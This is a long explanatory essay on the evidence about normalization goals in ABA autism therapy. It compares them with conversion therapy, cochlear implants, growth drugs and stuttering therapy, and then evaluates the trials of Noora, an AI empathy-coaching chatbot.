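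A much larger study, *Mental health outcomes associated with applied behavior analysis* (2025), used private insurance claims, so its results don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. It matched 17,120 autistic Americans under 18 who had received ABA with the same number who had no record of it. The ABA group had 30 percent higher odds of being hospitalized for their mental health. For example, if 5 in every 100 children in the comparison group were hospitalized, about 6.4 in every 100 in the ABA group would be.

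This is the best evidence of possible harm so far, but it has an obvious alternative explanation. Doctors are more likely to recommend ABA for children who hurt themselves or others, and those children are also more likely to end up in hospital. Matching can remove this bias only if the claims record how severe the behavior was, which they often don't. The researchers also found no relationship between the amount of ABA and post-traumatic stress, suicidality or the length of hospital stays. Leaf and colleagues' statement that no data link therapy hours to harm therefore still holds, but it is less reassuring now that a large study has linked harm to receiving the therapy at all. The researchers also could not test for damage that lasts into adulthood, which is what autistic critics mainly allege.

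### Masking and mental health

Critics who say that the goal itself does harm usually point to masking. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of mental health outcomes associated with camouflaging* (Khudiakova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 studies in which autistic people reported on their masking and mental health. Masking correlated positively with depression (0.36), anxiety (0.27) and social anxiety (0.24), and negatively with well-being (−0.13). Differences in masking statistically account for about 13 percent of the differences in depression scores.

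All of these studies measured everything at a single time, so they can't show what causes what. Masking may make people depressed, but anxious people may also mask more, and someone whose colleagues mock him has reason both to mask and to be unhappy. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies, including interview studies in which autistic people said that masking affected their mental health and that their mental health affected how much they masked.

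Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by following the same people over time. In *Camouflaging in autism*, van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025) gave 332 Dutch autistic adults the same questionnaires twice, about two years apart. Difficulties eased slightly among those who masked most and increased among those who masked little, the opposite of what we would expect if masking wears people down. The effect was tiny, adding less than one percentage point to the variation the researchers could explain, and it didn't appear for anxiety or depression separately.

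Part of this may be a statistical artifact. Heavy maskers started with more difficulties, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. The effect weakened but didn't vanish when the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score. The participants were also 52 years old on average and had probably been masking for decades, so any damage may have happened in their teens. The study is therefore a reason not to treat the harm as proven, but it doesn't show that masking is safe.

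Fear of other people's judgment may explain much of the link between masking and poor mental health. In *Continuity, change, and psychosocial predictors of camouflaging in autistic adults*, Zhuang, Bougoure and colleagues followed 226 adults for two years, although fewer than half completed the last round. Their masking hardly changed, and those who were more afraid of being judged badly tended to mask more later. *Social anxiety, not masking, may drive mental health struggles in autistic adults* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Bruna Roisenberg and colleagues of 113 autistic adults who wanted treatment for social anxiety. Those who masked more had more depression and distress, but masking no longer predicted either once the researchers accounted for social anxiety and social difficulties.

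That result is easy to overread, because if masking makes people anxious and the anxiety makes them depressed, then removing the part that anxiety explains also removes the harm masking did from the result. The most widely used test of masking, the CAT-Q, also includes questions about avoiding people and having to force oneself to socialize, which are much like the questions on a test of social anxiety. These are the CAT-Q questions most consistently linked to poor mental health. Hodge and Meltzoff also found similar links in people who aren't autistic, so some of what the test measures may be a strain that anyone feels when trying to fit in.

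Autistic people's own reports that masking exhausts them are a different kind of evidence. A man who says he comes home from work drained because he has watched his own face all day is a good witness to that, even if his report can't show whether masking causes depression ten years later. Exhaustion is itself a harm, and researchers can take it seriously without a longitudinal study.

### From masking to therapy that teaches it

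Normalization goals would harm people through masking only if therapy made children mask more, the habit lasted, and it hurt them. The studies above are only about whether masking hurts. The Dutch participants were diagnosed with autism at 44 on average, so nearly all of them must have learned to mask without a therapist's help. Anyone who uses such findings to condemn ABA is assuming that masking has the same effects whether people learn it alone or from a therapist.

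They might not. A child who practices looking at faces from the age of three may eventually do it without effort, as people do with table manners. Or she may find it just as unpleasant at twenty but be unable to stop, whereas an adult who chose to mask can drop it among friends. Therapy could also lead to masking through fear. A boy whose teacher marks him every day on whether he made eye contact may come to fear that people are always judging him, and in Zhuang's study this kind of fear predicted later masking. These effects are all plausible, but none of these studies tested for them.

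Hodge and Meltzoff advise caution about interventions that encourage masking. This is sensible when the benefit is doubtful, and close to Ne'eman's view that people who want to teach passing should have to justify it. But their advice is a judgment about how to act under uncertainty, and critics shouldn't cite it as a finding that such therapy causes depression.

### The double empathy problem

Acting typical might be worth teaching despite its harms if autistic people couldn't get along with others without it. Clinicians have often assumed they can't, because the diagnostic criteria describe autism partly as a deficit in social communication. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the double empathy problem. Suppose a non-autistic woman asks an autistic friend whether he likes her new haircut.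 He says no because he thinks she wants to know, and she thinks he is being cruel. Each has misread the other, but traditionally only he would get social skills training.

*Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* (Rum, Genzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In one experiment, viewers watched people describe emotional events from their own lives, and tracked the autistic speakers' feelings less accurately than the non-autistic speakers'. Other studies found that non-autistic people judge autistic people as more awkward and less likable after a brief meeting or a short video.

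Rum and colleagues then showed viewers a video of an autistic man telling a story, less than two minutes long, about a relationship that had ended. He recorded two introductions, only one of which mentioned that he was autistic. Among 99 students of social sciences and humanities, those who heard that he was autistic judged his emotions more accurately and were more interested in meeting him. Science and engineering students who heard this were no more interested in meeting him but were more willing to work with him, and adults outside the university felt more empathy when they knew. The story was the same for everyone, so the man didn't have to act more typical to be received better. But the viewers all saw only one man, and it is easier to be kind to a sad stranger on video than to a colleague who interrupts. Disclosing a diagnosis can also lead to discrimination.

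### What happened when people passed on a story

Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the theory with a version of the children's game Telephone. Each person in a chain retold a story to the next, and the researchers counted how many details survived. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The all-autistic chains should lose the most details if autistic people simply communicate badly, but the mixed chains should lose the most if the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people.

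The 2020 study had 72 participants, 24 in each kind of chain, according to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*. The autistic chains kept as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost them faster. These results became some of the most widely cited evidence for the double empathy problem.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. Each chain had six places, and participants passed on two passages, one fictional and one factual, each scored out of 30. The researchers told about two-thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic.

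| Question | 2020 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Did autistic chains keep as many details as non-autistic ones? | Yes | Yes overall, but they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster |
| Did mixed chains do worse? | Yes | No |
| Did people get on better within their own group? | Yes | Non-autistic people did, but rapport in autistic chains was about the same as in mixed ones |

Contrary to the main prediction, the mixed chains did not do worse this time. The results for the fictional story were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored chain type as under one that included it, and those for the factual passage were 125 times as likely. The faster loss in autistic chains was small, barely statistically significant, and unpredicted, so it may be due to chance.

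Participants also rated their rapport with each partner on a scale from 0 to 500. People telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than tellers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than tellers in autistic chains. Listeners in non-autistic chains rated it 22 points higher than listeners in mixed chains and 21 points higher than listeners in autistic chains, but the second difference was not statistically significant. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who didn't. The difference among tellers was similar but just missed significance.

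Crompton and colleagues suggest that the second sample was more varied in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and that these differences may have hidden the effect of autism. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The first study had only three chains of each kind, and because each person in a chain relied on what the previous person remembered, one forgetful participant near the start could lower a third of the mixed group's results.

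The larger study therefore removes the best experimental support for the idea that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people. It doesn't support the deficit view either, because chains that included autistic people passed on the passages about as well as chains that didn't. On this task, autistic adults didn't need to become more typical to communicate.

Some of them may have been acting typical already. Crompton and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't measure masking. They also excluded anyone diagnosed with social anxiety disorder, which will have removed some of the people who find such meetings hardest. All the participants could speak, and their average IQ was high, so the results don't extend to someone like Jonah Lutz. And retelling a short passage is much easier than making a friend, which requires people to take turns and guess what is on each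 other's minds.

### Where acting typical helps

Being understood is only part of getting along with people. An autistic applicant may explain her experience clearly in a job interview and still be turned down because she looked at the table. In a doctoral study of 148 autistic adults that Khudiakova and colleagues include in their review, people who masked more had done better at work and in education but also had more mental health problems. The study can't show that masking caused either, but both findings are what we would expect if masking helps people succeed and harms their mental health.

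An autistic adviser to the Dutch study had been open about the diagnosis for a few years, then went back to hiding it. The adviser said hiding it had serious downsides and weighed them every day, but concluded that "this balancing act gives me enough." An adult can make that decision and change it after moving to a more tolerant workplace, but a therapist who trains a four-year-old to act typical decides for the child and has to guess how tolerant the child's colleagues will be in twenty years.

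### Whether losing the diagnosis makes life better

If typical behavior were the route to a good life, people who lose their autism diagnosis should be better off than those who keep it. The psychologist Deborah Fein and colleagues published the best-known study of such people in 2013. They found 34 children and young adults who had been diagnosed before age five and no longer met the criteria. On most tests of language and social ability, they did about as well as people who had never been autistic.

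Such studies are good evidence that some people really change, but not that losing the diagnosis improves their lives. Fein's group included only people who had typical friends and attended ordinary classes without special help for autism. Since they were selected partly for doing well, their success doesn't show that losing the diagnosis helped them. A fair comparison would include everyone who stopped meeting the criteria, even those who are lonely or worn out, and match them with autistic people who had similar language and IQ as small children.

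In the British follow-up study, childhood autistic traits didn't predict mental health or friendships at 23, so losing the diagnosis might not improve well-being much. It would also matter whether someone had lost the diagnosis by overcoming difficulties or by masking them.

### A study that could settle the question of harm

To find out whether normalization goals do harm, researchers would have to separate them from the rest of the therapy. Assigning children to eye-contact training would be hard to justify, since many professionals now reject it, but researchers could recruit clinics that already teach eye contact and keeping hands still, and randomly choose half of them to stop. Both groups would go on teaching communication, safety and self-care, so any later difference between the children would probably come from the dropped goals. Researchers could separately assign some clinics in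 each group to end a task whenever a child refuses it, which would show whether the harm comes from the goal or the method.

Adults who had the therapy as children should choose the outcomes before the trial begins. The researchers would need to include both adults who are grateful for it and adults who are angry about it, and to measure possible gains as well as harms. The group might ask whether participants have friends they can relax with, how tired they are after school, and whether they feel able to say no. For children who can't answer questions, observers who don't know which clinic a child attends could record sleep, self-injury and signs of distress.

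The CAT-Q would not be suitable as the main measure. Researchers have validated it only for people aged 16 and over, and *The use and misuse of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire* (2026) advises clinicians against using it to judge the results of an intervention. Former clients' approval would not be enough either, because years of praise for acting typical may have shaped their views.

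The choice of outcome also determines how many children the trial needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in hospitalization from 5 to 6.4 percent, it would need roughly 4,300 children in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in a well-being score would take only about 175 in each. Both numbers would be higher if the trial randomized whole clinics. Rare harms are therefore better studied with insurance records, preferably ones that show how severe each child's behavior was before treatment.

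The follow-up would have to last until the children were adults, because many former clients say they only understood then what the therapy had done to them. Parents choosing a clinic now can't wait twenty years, but the records of sleep, distress and refusals could show within a year whether dropping the eye-contact lessons had made the children's days easier.

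## What happened in four similar disputes

Parents and clinicians have also argued over how far to make other children resemble the majority, and some of those children are now adults who can judge the result. Professionals first measured success by how masculine boys' play was, how well deaf children spoke, how much short children grew and how fluently people who stutter spoke. People with the same traits objected each time. Most professionals eventually stopped trying to make boys' play more masculine. Treatment continued in the other three disputes, but researchers began to measure more of what the people being treated cared about.

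### Attempts to change gender behavior and sexual orientation

In 1974, thirteen years before his autism study, Ivar Lovaas and his doctoral student George Rekers reported on a four-year-old boy they called Kraig. *The weight of harm* (Johnson, 2022) gives his real name, Kirk Murphy, and describes the treatment. In the clinic, Kirk's mother praised him for playing with toys the researchers considered masculine and ignored him when he chose feminine ones. At home, he earned blue tokens for chores and other useful behavior, and red tokens for playing with dolls or girls. When he got a red token, he could lose a blue one, be put in time-out or be spanked by his father.

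Rekers and Lovaas wanted to spare Kirk ridicule and to prevent what they saw as sexual deviance in adulthood, including some forms of homosexuality. They used his play as a proxy for success, counting a toy submachine gun toward it and a baby bottle against it. The treatment worked by that measure, but Kirk's masculine play didn't continue when he was alone. Rekers and Lovaas suspected that he was "going underground," which autistic adults would recognize as masking.

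Behavior analysts submitted two critiques to the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* in 1975, but the journal did not publish them until 1977. In *What Type of Sex-Role Behavior Should Behavior Modifiers Promote?*, Winkler (1977) pointed out that nobody knew how many boys like Kirk would grow up gay or transgender without treatment, and that gay people outside clinics and prisons were as well adjusted as anyone else. He asked "to whom does the therapist owe first allegiance," and listed the client, the therapist's own values and social norms. Even he treated the parents as the client, so his list left out the boy.

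In *Implications of the Stereotyping and Modification of Sex Role* (1977), Nordyke, Baer and colleagues distinguished the child's interests from his parents' concern. They wrote that a therapist who acts only on that concern has become the parents' agent. They suggested consulting feminists, gay and lesbian organizations and children's rights advocates, but acknowledged that the therapists might still have made the same decision. They also proposed other goals useful to a child of either sex, such as learning to throw a ball or defend himself. Donald Baer had helped write the 1968 paper that defined applied behavior analysis, so the criticism came partly from a central figure in the field.

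Rekers replied that parents could legitimately ask a therapist, on moral grounds, to prevent homosexuality in their child, even if the child might otherwise grow up to be what he called a "contented homosexual." This is the most extreme form of the argument for parental judgment, because it makes the child's happiness irrelevant. It also departs from the best-interests standard, under which a parent's moral disapproval would not outweigh a good life for the child.

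Kirk Murphy died by suicide in 2003. His death alone can't establish what the treatment did to him, but his brother and mother remembered the punishments as severe, and his mother told CNN that people would now call them abuse.

In October 2020 the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an article without withdrawing it. The editors said the study would be unethical today, but that the evidence did not show it was clearly unethical by the standards of 1974. They cited its federal funding and the psychiatric opinion of the time. Johnson, who wants a retraction, replies that the government was also still funding the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972, and that American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their manual of disorders in 1973. The 1973 decision is weaker evidence than it seems, because it didn't cover children's gender behavior, for which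 psychiatrists added a diagnosis in 1980. Baer's objection is better evidence, because it shows that a leading behavior analyst of the time could already see that the study had failed to establish why the change in his behavior mattered to the boy.

#### The evidence of harm

In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force concluded that recent research was too weak to show whether attempts to change sexual orientation were effective or safe. It also found that such attempts were unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction, and that some people had experienced harm, according to *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*. Later evidence comes largely from surveys. *Geographic distribution of conversion therapy prevalence in Canada* cites one in which gay, bisexual and other sexual minority men who had been through such attempts reported more loneliness, suicidal thoughts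 and suicide attempts. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* cites another in which transgender adolescents exposed to attempts to change their gender identity were 55 percent more likely to attempt suicide and more than twice as likely to run away.

*Reducing Disparities and Improving Mental Health for Transgender Persons* calls the evidence that these attempts cause harm robust. That seems too strong for survey evidence, because parents who send a child to be changed may also reject the child in other ways. But there is little evidence on the other side. *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects* reports large improvements in depression, but its conclusion is about people who said they had changed their orientation. This is the same problem as judging the loss of an autism diagnosis by the people who did best. The paper also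 relies partly on a study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who apologized for it in 2012.

The size of the harm is uncertain, but the treatment rarely achieves its goal and may endanger the patient, which makes it hard to defend. Major medical and psychological associations now oppose it.

#### The law in 2026

As of June 12, 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., prohibited licensed professionals from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *State Conversion Therapy Laws* (2026). These laws don't apply to religious providers.

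Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counselor, challenged her state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. She uses only conversation and says that she lets clients, including minors, choose their own goals, which for some means reducing unwanted attractions. On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the ban, as applied to her, discriminated based on viewpoint, because it allowed her to support a client's gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to avoid one. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, which must now apply a much stricter test.

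Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority, but wrote that a law neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She argued that Chiles was a licensed professional treating minors and that states have long regulated medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*.

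Colorado has since tried another approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Civil Actions for Conversion Therapy Survivors* (2026), in force since July 1, lets injured patients sue a licensed mental health professional who tried to steer them toward a predetermined sexual orientation or gender identity. They can sue at any age. The definition in *House Bill 26-1322* applies whichever outcome the professional had in mind. The law therefore relies on the treated person's later judgment, along with proof of injury. Pluta (2026) reported in *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* that Michigan agreed on July 31 to stop enforcing its own ban.

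The ruling gives little protection to treatment like Kirk Murphy's, because tokens and spankings aren't speech, and Chiles didn't object to banning physical punishment. For the same reason, a state that wanted to stop therapists from using rewards to drill eye contact would probably face fewer constitutional problems than Colorado did.

People still disagree about how to treat a teenager who asks for help to change. She may have thought it through, or she may be repeating what her parents want. People also disagree about how much to ban. The rapid review, for example, counts delaying affirmation of a young person's gender as a possible conversion practice even when the clinician calls it caution.

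### Cochlear implants for deaf children

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve through electrodes that a surgeon places in the inner ear. The US Food and Drug Administration approved implants for children aged two and older in 1990. Researchers judged them mainly by how well children recognized speech and learned to talk.

In 1991, the National Association of the Deaf condemned the FDA's approval of cochlear implants for children as scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound, and complained that the agency had not formally consulted deaf organizations. Many Deaf people (the capital letter refers to a culture) consider themselves a minority with its own language. They also remembered schools that had forbidden signing and spent years drilling children in speech. To them, the implant looked like another attempt to make deaf children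 pass as hearing.

Later research showed that many children benefited from cochlear implants. John Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 children for three years after they received implants, all before the age of five. The children's spoken language improved faster than their earlier progress had predicted, and those who received implants youngest improved fastest. On average, the children still lagged behind hearing children.

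In 2000, the National Association of the Deaf replaced its condemnation of cochlear implants with a statement that respected parents' right to choose one. It called the device a tool, not a cure, and urged families to keep using sign language. Implants had improved by then, and thousands of deaf children already had one. The association still opposed the idea that a deaf child needs to become a hearing one.

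Parents can't simply wait, mainly because children learn a first language most easily in their first years. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) tested deaf adults who had learned English at school. Those who had used sign language from early childhood did about as well on English grammar as hearing people who had learned English as a second language, while those who had had little language of any kind in early childhood did much worse. Delay therefore does the most harm to a child who can't hear speech and isn't taught to sign. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born.

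This gives parents a reason to act early, but they can choose an implant and also learn to sign, so that the child has a language even if the implant doesn't work well. The remaining dispute is whether signing slows speech. Ann Geers and colleagues (2017) found that over 70 percent of implanted children whose families didn't sign had age-appropriate spoken language by late elementary school, compared with 39 percent of those whose families signed for three years or more. But parents may have kept signing because speech was going badly, and few of them signed fluently. The study can't show what happens when a child with an implant grows up with good sign language.

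Teenagers who received cochlear implants as children generally speak well of them. Alexandra Wheeler and colleagues (2007) interviewed 29 British teenagers and found mostly positive views. Many of the teenagers did not think of themselves as simply deaf or hearing. People who gave up their implants may have been less likely to take part in such studies.

### Drugs that increase growth in achondroplasia

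Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, results from an overactive gene that slows bone growth. About four in five children with it have parents of average height, so parents usually decide about a trait they have never had. The drug vosoritide partly counteracts the gene's effect. Children take it as a daily injection until their bones stop growing.

In the main trial, Ravi Savarirayan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 121 children aged 5 to 17 to vosoritide or a placebo. After a year, children on the drug were growing 1.57 centimeters a year faster than those on the placebo, but showed no clear gain in quality of life. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 based on growth rate, on condition that the manufacturer also study final adult height, so the required follow-up was also about growth.

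Many people with dwarfism questioned the purpose of the extra centimeters the drug offered. Members of Little People of America, the largest US organization of people with dwarfism, disagreed about it. Some parents welcomed the drug, while others feared it would make children think their bodies were wrong, or would eventually shrink their community. The organization pressed researchers to study the condition's medical complications instead of treating height as the problem.

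Those complications are serious. The opening at the base of the skull can be so narrow that it presses on an infant's brainstem and stops her breathing. Many adults develop pain or weakness because their spinal canal is too narrow, and short arms can make it hard to wash or use the toilet unaided. Faster growth might prevent some of these problems, but measuring growth rate alone can't establish whether it does.

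Later trials have measured more than growth. In a trial of navepegritide, a weekly injection, reported in 2025, 84 children aged 2 to 11 took the drug or a placebo for a year. Compared with the placebo group, the treated children grew 1.49 centimeters a year faster and their legs became straighter. The investigators also used questionnaires about physical functioning. In a trial of infigratinib, which children take by mouth, also reported in 2025, those on the highest dose grew about 2.5 centimeters a year faster than before treatment, and their legs became slightly longer relative to their upper bodies. That trial had no placebo group. A larger placebo-controlled trial of infigratinib still used growth rate as its primary outcome, with body proportions as a secondary one.

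Straighter legs and better proportions are closer to what a person with achondroplasia might want, but they are still proxies. A trial designed to answer the critics would count spinal operations, nights of interrupted breathing, and tasks a child can do without help. Researchers have reported better physical quality-of-life scores after three years on vosoritide, mainly in children who gained the most height. But all of those children were taking the drug, so we can't tell whether their scores would have risen without it. Few people who started it as small children are old enough to say whether they are glad they took it.

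### Stuttering therapy

People who stutter repeat or stretch sounds, or get stuck before a word. Therapists have long measured stuttering by the percentage of syllables affected, so someone who stutters on 9 of 300 syllables scores 3 percent. The count is easy to repeat, and it suited the behavior therapists who began treating stuttering with rewards, penalties and slow, stretched-out speech in the 1950s and 1960s.

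A man who orders chicken because he expects to stutter on "beef" can score zero on a count of stuttered words. Joseph Sheehan, a psychologist who stuttered, compared stuttering to an iceberg, with the fear and shame out of sight. He wanted clients to stop hiding their stutter. Charles Van Riper, another therapist who stuttered, taught people to stutter with less effort. Both objected to using fluency as the measure of success decades before a stuttering pride movement, partly inspired by disability rights, began arguing that listeners should learn to wait.

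Treatment can make young children who stutter more fluent. In the Lidcombe Program, parents praise a child's smooth speech and sometimes gently point out a stutter. Mark Jones and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 54 preschoolers to the program or to the usual services. Nine months later, the Lidcombe children stuttered on 1.5 percent of syllables and the others on 3.9 percent. Most young children who stutter eventually stop without treatment, so a therapist can often watch a child for some months before starting.

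Treatment is harder for adults, who may speak fluently in the clinic and relapse outside it, or find that controlling every word is more tiring than stuttering. Ross Menzies and colleagues (2008) taught a fluency technique to 30 adults and gave some of them cognitive behavioral therapy as well. The therapy reduced anxiety and avoidance but did not make those who received it more fluent than the others, so a researcher who counted only stuttered syllables would have missed its benefits.

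By the 1980s, researchers were asking listeners how natural a client's speech sounded. This detected the robotic fluency that some techniques produced, but it still relied on the listener's judgment rather than the speaker's. In 2006, Scott Yaruss and Robert Quesal published a questionnaire that asks speakers about their reactions to stuttering, their difficulty in everyday conversations and the effects on their quality of life. In 2020, Christopher Constantino and colleagues published a study of spontaneity, meaning how freely people speak without planning around a stutter. A person who stops avoiding difficult words could improve on that measure while stuttering more often.

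Therapists still disagree about whether stuttering treatment should aim for fluency at all. Some think that offering fluency as a goal teaches shame, while others think that refusing it overrides clients who want it. An adult can decide for herself, but with a four-year-old, the therapist has to weigh a good chance of recovery without help against the risk that a lasting stutter will be harder to treat later.

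### How autism compares

Four features help explain why these disputes went differently. The same features also divide autism therapy into two kinds, because practicing eye contact has little in common with learning to ask for help.

| Case | Can the decision wait? | Does the trait cause suffering apart from stigma? | Can the person reverse it? | What do treated people later say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
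| Changing sexual orientation or gender behavior | Yes | Being gay does not; some transgender people are distressed by their bodies | They can leave therapy, but harm may last | Many report harm, some report benefit |
| Cochlear implants | Only at a cost to spoken language | Deafness itself need not, but lack of early language does lasting damage | They can switch the device off, but surgery may destroy remaining hearing | Mostly positive, in small studies |
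| Growth drugs | Only while the bones are growing | Often, through complications | They can stop, but keep the added height | Too few are adults |
| Stuttering therapy | Often, for some months in young children | Often, through effort and loss of control | Mostly, though habits of hiding can persist | Mixed |
| Autism: eye contact and harmless stimming | Usually | Rarely | Unknown after years of early training | Mixed, with strong objections |
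| Autism: communication and safety | No | Yes, when needs go unmet or the person gets hurt | Few would want to | Mostly positive about the skills |

The comparison with Kirk Murphy is closest for eye contact and hand-flapping. Lovaas used rewards and punishments on both kinds of behavior, and the justification was partly that other children would be cruel. In both cases the child could learn to hide the behavior without wanting to give it up. But a gay man needs no treatment once other people leave him alone, whereas Jonah Lutz would still run into traffic however tolerant people were. Critics who describe all ABA as conversion therapy overlook his needs, and defenders are also wrong when they use those needs to justify training another child to keep her hands still.

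Deaf children provide the best argument for starting early, because they can lose something that later teaching may not restore. The same reasoning supports giving a nonspeaking autistic child a way to communicate as soon as possible, through speech, signs or a device. It doesn't support early eye-contact training, because an autistic person who wants to practice eye contact can still do so as an adult. The comparison is imperfect even for communication. Deaf children readily learn sign language, a complete alternative to speech, if people around them use it, but some autistic children struggle with every form of language adults offer. A normalization goal is closer to schools' old rule against signing than to a cochlear implant, which gives a child access to sound without requiring her to act as if she could hear.

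Achondroplasia, like autism, can bring both stigma and medical problems, and in both cases researchers chose an outcome they could measure within a year. A trial of autism therapy that reports only IQ has much the same weakness as a growth trial that reports only height. However, three extra centimeters of height take no effort to keep, while a girl who learns to look people in the eye may have to work at it in every conversation for the rest of her life.

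The stuttering dispute is the closest of the four to the one over eye contact and stimming, because in both the behavior is easy to count and hiding it takes effort that the count leaves out. The main difference is that people who stutter usually dislike the feeling of being stuck, while many autistic people enjoy stimming or rely on it to stay calm, so they may have less reason to want the behavior to change. Most people who stutter can also eventually explain what they want from therapy, and some autistic people can't. With autistic children who can, behavior analysts could borrow the method and ask, each time they count a child's eye contact, how hard it was and whether she would rather have looked away.

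## What each answer would change in an AI social coach

Software could easily ask an autistic user after every exercise how hard it was. Noora, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built to coach autistic people in conversation, instead checks whether the user's reply shows enough empathy. Its designers had to decide what counts as an empathetic reply, and Noora would teach different things if they had relied on someone else's judgment.

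### How Noora works

Each exercise begins with a statement such as "My current job is too stressful." The user classifies it as positive, neutral or negative, and Noora marks the answer right or wrong. He then types or speaks a reply, which a language model grades as correct or incorrect. If the reply is correct, Noora praises him and shows confetti on the screen. If it is incorrect, Noora explains the problem and shows a better answer. For example, if he replied "Well mine isn't," Noora would tell him that he seemed not to care, and suggest sympathizing and asking whether the speaker was looking for another job.

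*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* reports that Koegel, Ponder and colleagues prepared about 330 statements in advance, some with a language model's help, and checked every one so that Noora couldn't improvise something inappropriate. They also wrote the sample answers. Only the grading and feedback happen live, because people can show empathy in too many ways for a fixed list to cover. The grader is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The team didn't retrain it, but gave it instructions and a few example replies with the feedback they wanted. Another group could therefore change what Noora teaches by rewriting the instructions and examples.

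The researchers also tested whether the lessons carried over to conversations with people. They counted a reply as empathetic if it was relevant and showed understanding or offered comfort. When someone said they'd had the worst day, "Bummer" and "That stinks" passed, while "Uh huh," silence and "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" failed. This standard allows for different styles but counts only what a person says at the time, so someone who said nothing and sent a kind message an hour later would fail.

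Users already recognized the mood of Noora's statements about 93 percent of the time. Telling good news from bad is easy, but the result suggests that many users noticed the feeling and lacked only the expected words.

### What the trial measured

In the 2025 trial, 15 autistic people used Noora for about four weeks while 15 others waited. They were 11 to 35 years old, though nobody in the Noora group was over 26. All could hold a 20-minute conversation, and in a first video call they had replied with empathy no more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers asked the Noora group to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, 200 in total. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), a news item from the institute that helped fund the work, reported that 71 percent of users improved within the program and that the group's score in a video call rose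 by an average of 38 percent.

The 71 percent is 10 of 14 people. Koegel and colleagues compared each user's first 50 replies with the last 50, leaving out one person who had done only 55 exercises. Ten users got more replies right, by about 6.6 on average. One got the same number right, two got one fewer and one got six fewer. The waiting group didn't use the program, so there is nothing to compare these changes with. Noora also graded the replies, so users could improve by learning which replies it marks as right, whether or not other people found them more considerate.

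Two people checked 300 of Noora's grades and agreed with 85 percent of them. In every disagreement the paper describes, Noora had rejected a reply that seemed fine to the checkers. For example, one user answered "I've been feeling really stressed out lately" with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong for "pivoting the focus" onto the user. Noora had rejected about half of the 300 replies, so if all 45 disagreements were of this kind, roughly three in ten of its rejections were wrong. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still apply the team's standard.

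The 38 percent is a gain in percentage points, measured on video calls in which a specialist in special education or behavior analysis worked at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news into an informal chat. The Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose by an average of 37.67 points, compared with 2.53 in the waiting group. If a call had only five pieces of news, each reply counted for 20 points, so the average user gave about two more empathetic replies than before. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The group's average went from 16.67 to 50.94 percent, a rise of 34.27 points rather than 37.67, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

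Some improvement is likely, because the specialist almost never knew who had used Noora and the difference in gains was statistically significant, but its size is much less certain. The Noora group started 12 points below the waiting group, which left it more room to rise, and finished about 20 points above it. After a malfunction, the researchers also replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with ten newcomers matched to people in the waiting group. These replacements made up two-thirds of the final Noora group, which undoes much of the benefit of random assignment.

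The two measures can differ widely. One user got 88 percent of the first 50 replies right in the program but only 20 percent in the first video call. Both scores later reached 100 percent.

The trial didn't measure employment or relationships, which were the reasons for teaching the skill. Ten of the 15 users enjoyed the program, 14 would recommend it, and 11 said they regularly used what they had learned. The number who felt confident responding to other people's good or bad news rose from seven to nine. The researchers didn't ask users how tiring the new replies were.

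### The case for Noora and the objection to it

Lynn Koegel, who leads the project, says that many autistic people get poor services or none, and that professional sessions can be very expensive (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Noora lets them practice anywhere, at any time. Koegel says it targets specific difficulties that can get in the way of relationships and jobs. Its developers stress that users are volunteers, and 51 of 53 people said they wanted to improve their socializing. After twenty autistic adolescents and adults tried an early version, the team used their comments to refine the feedback, add the confetti and make the mood of the statements clearer.

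In a second study, three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts. Job coaches would mention a mistake at work or say they felt overwhelmed, then record how the intern responded. One intern's share of empathetic replies rose from about 50 percent to between 75 and 100 percent, and the other two also improved. This test is closer to ordinary life than a scheduled video call, but the coaches both started the exchanges and recorded the answers. Three interns are also too few to show whether the practice helps people keep jobs.

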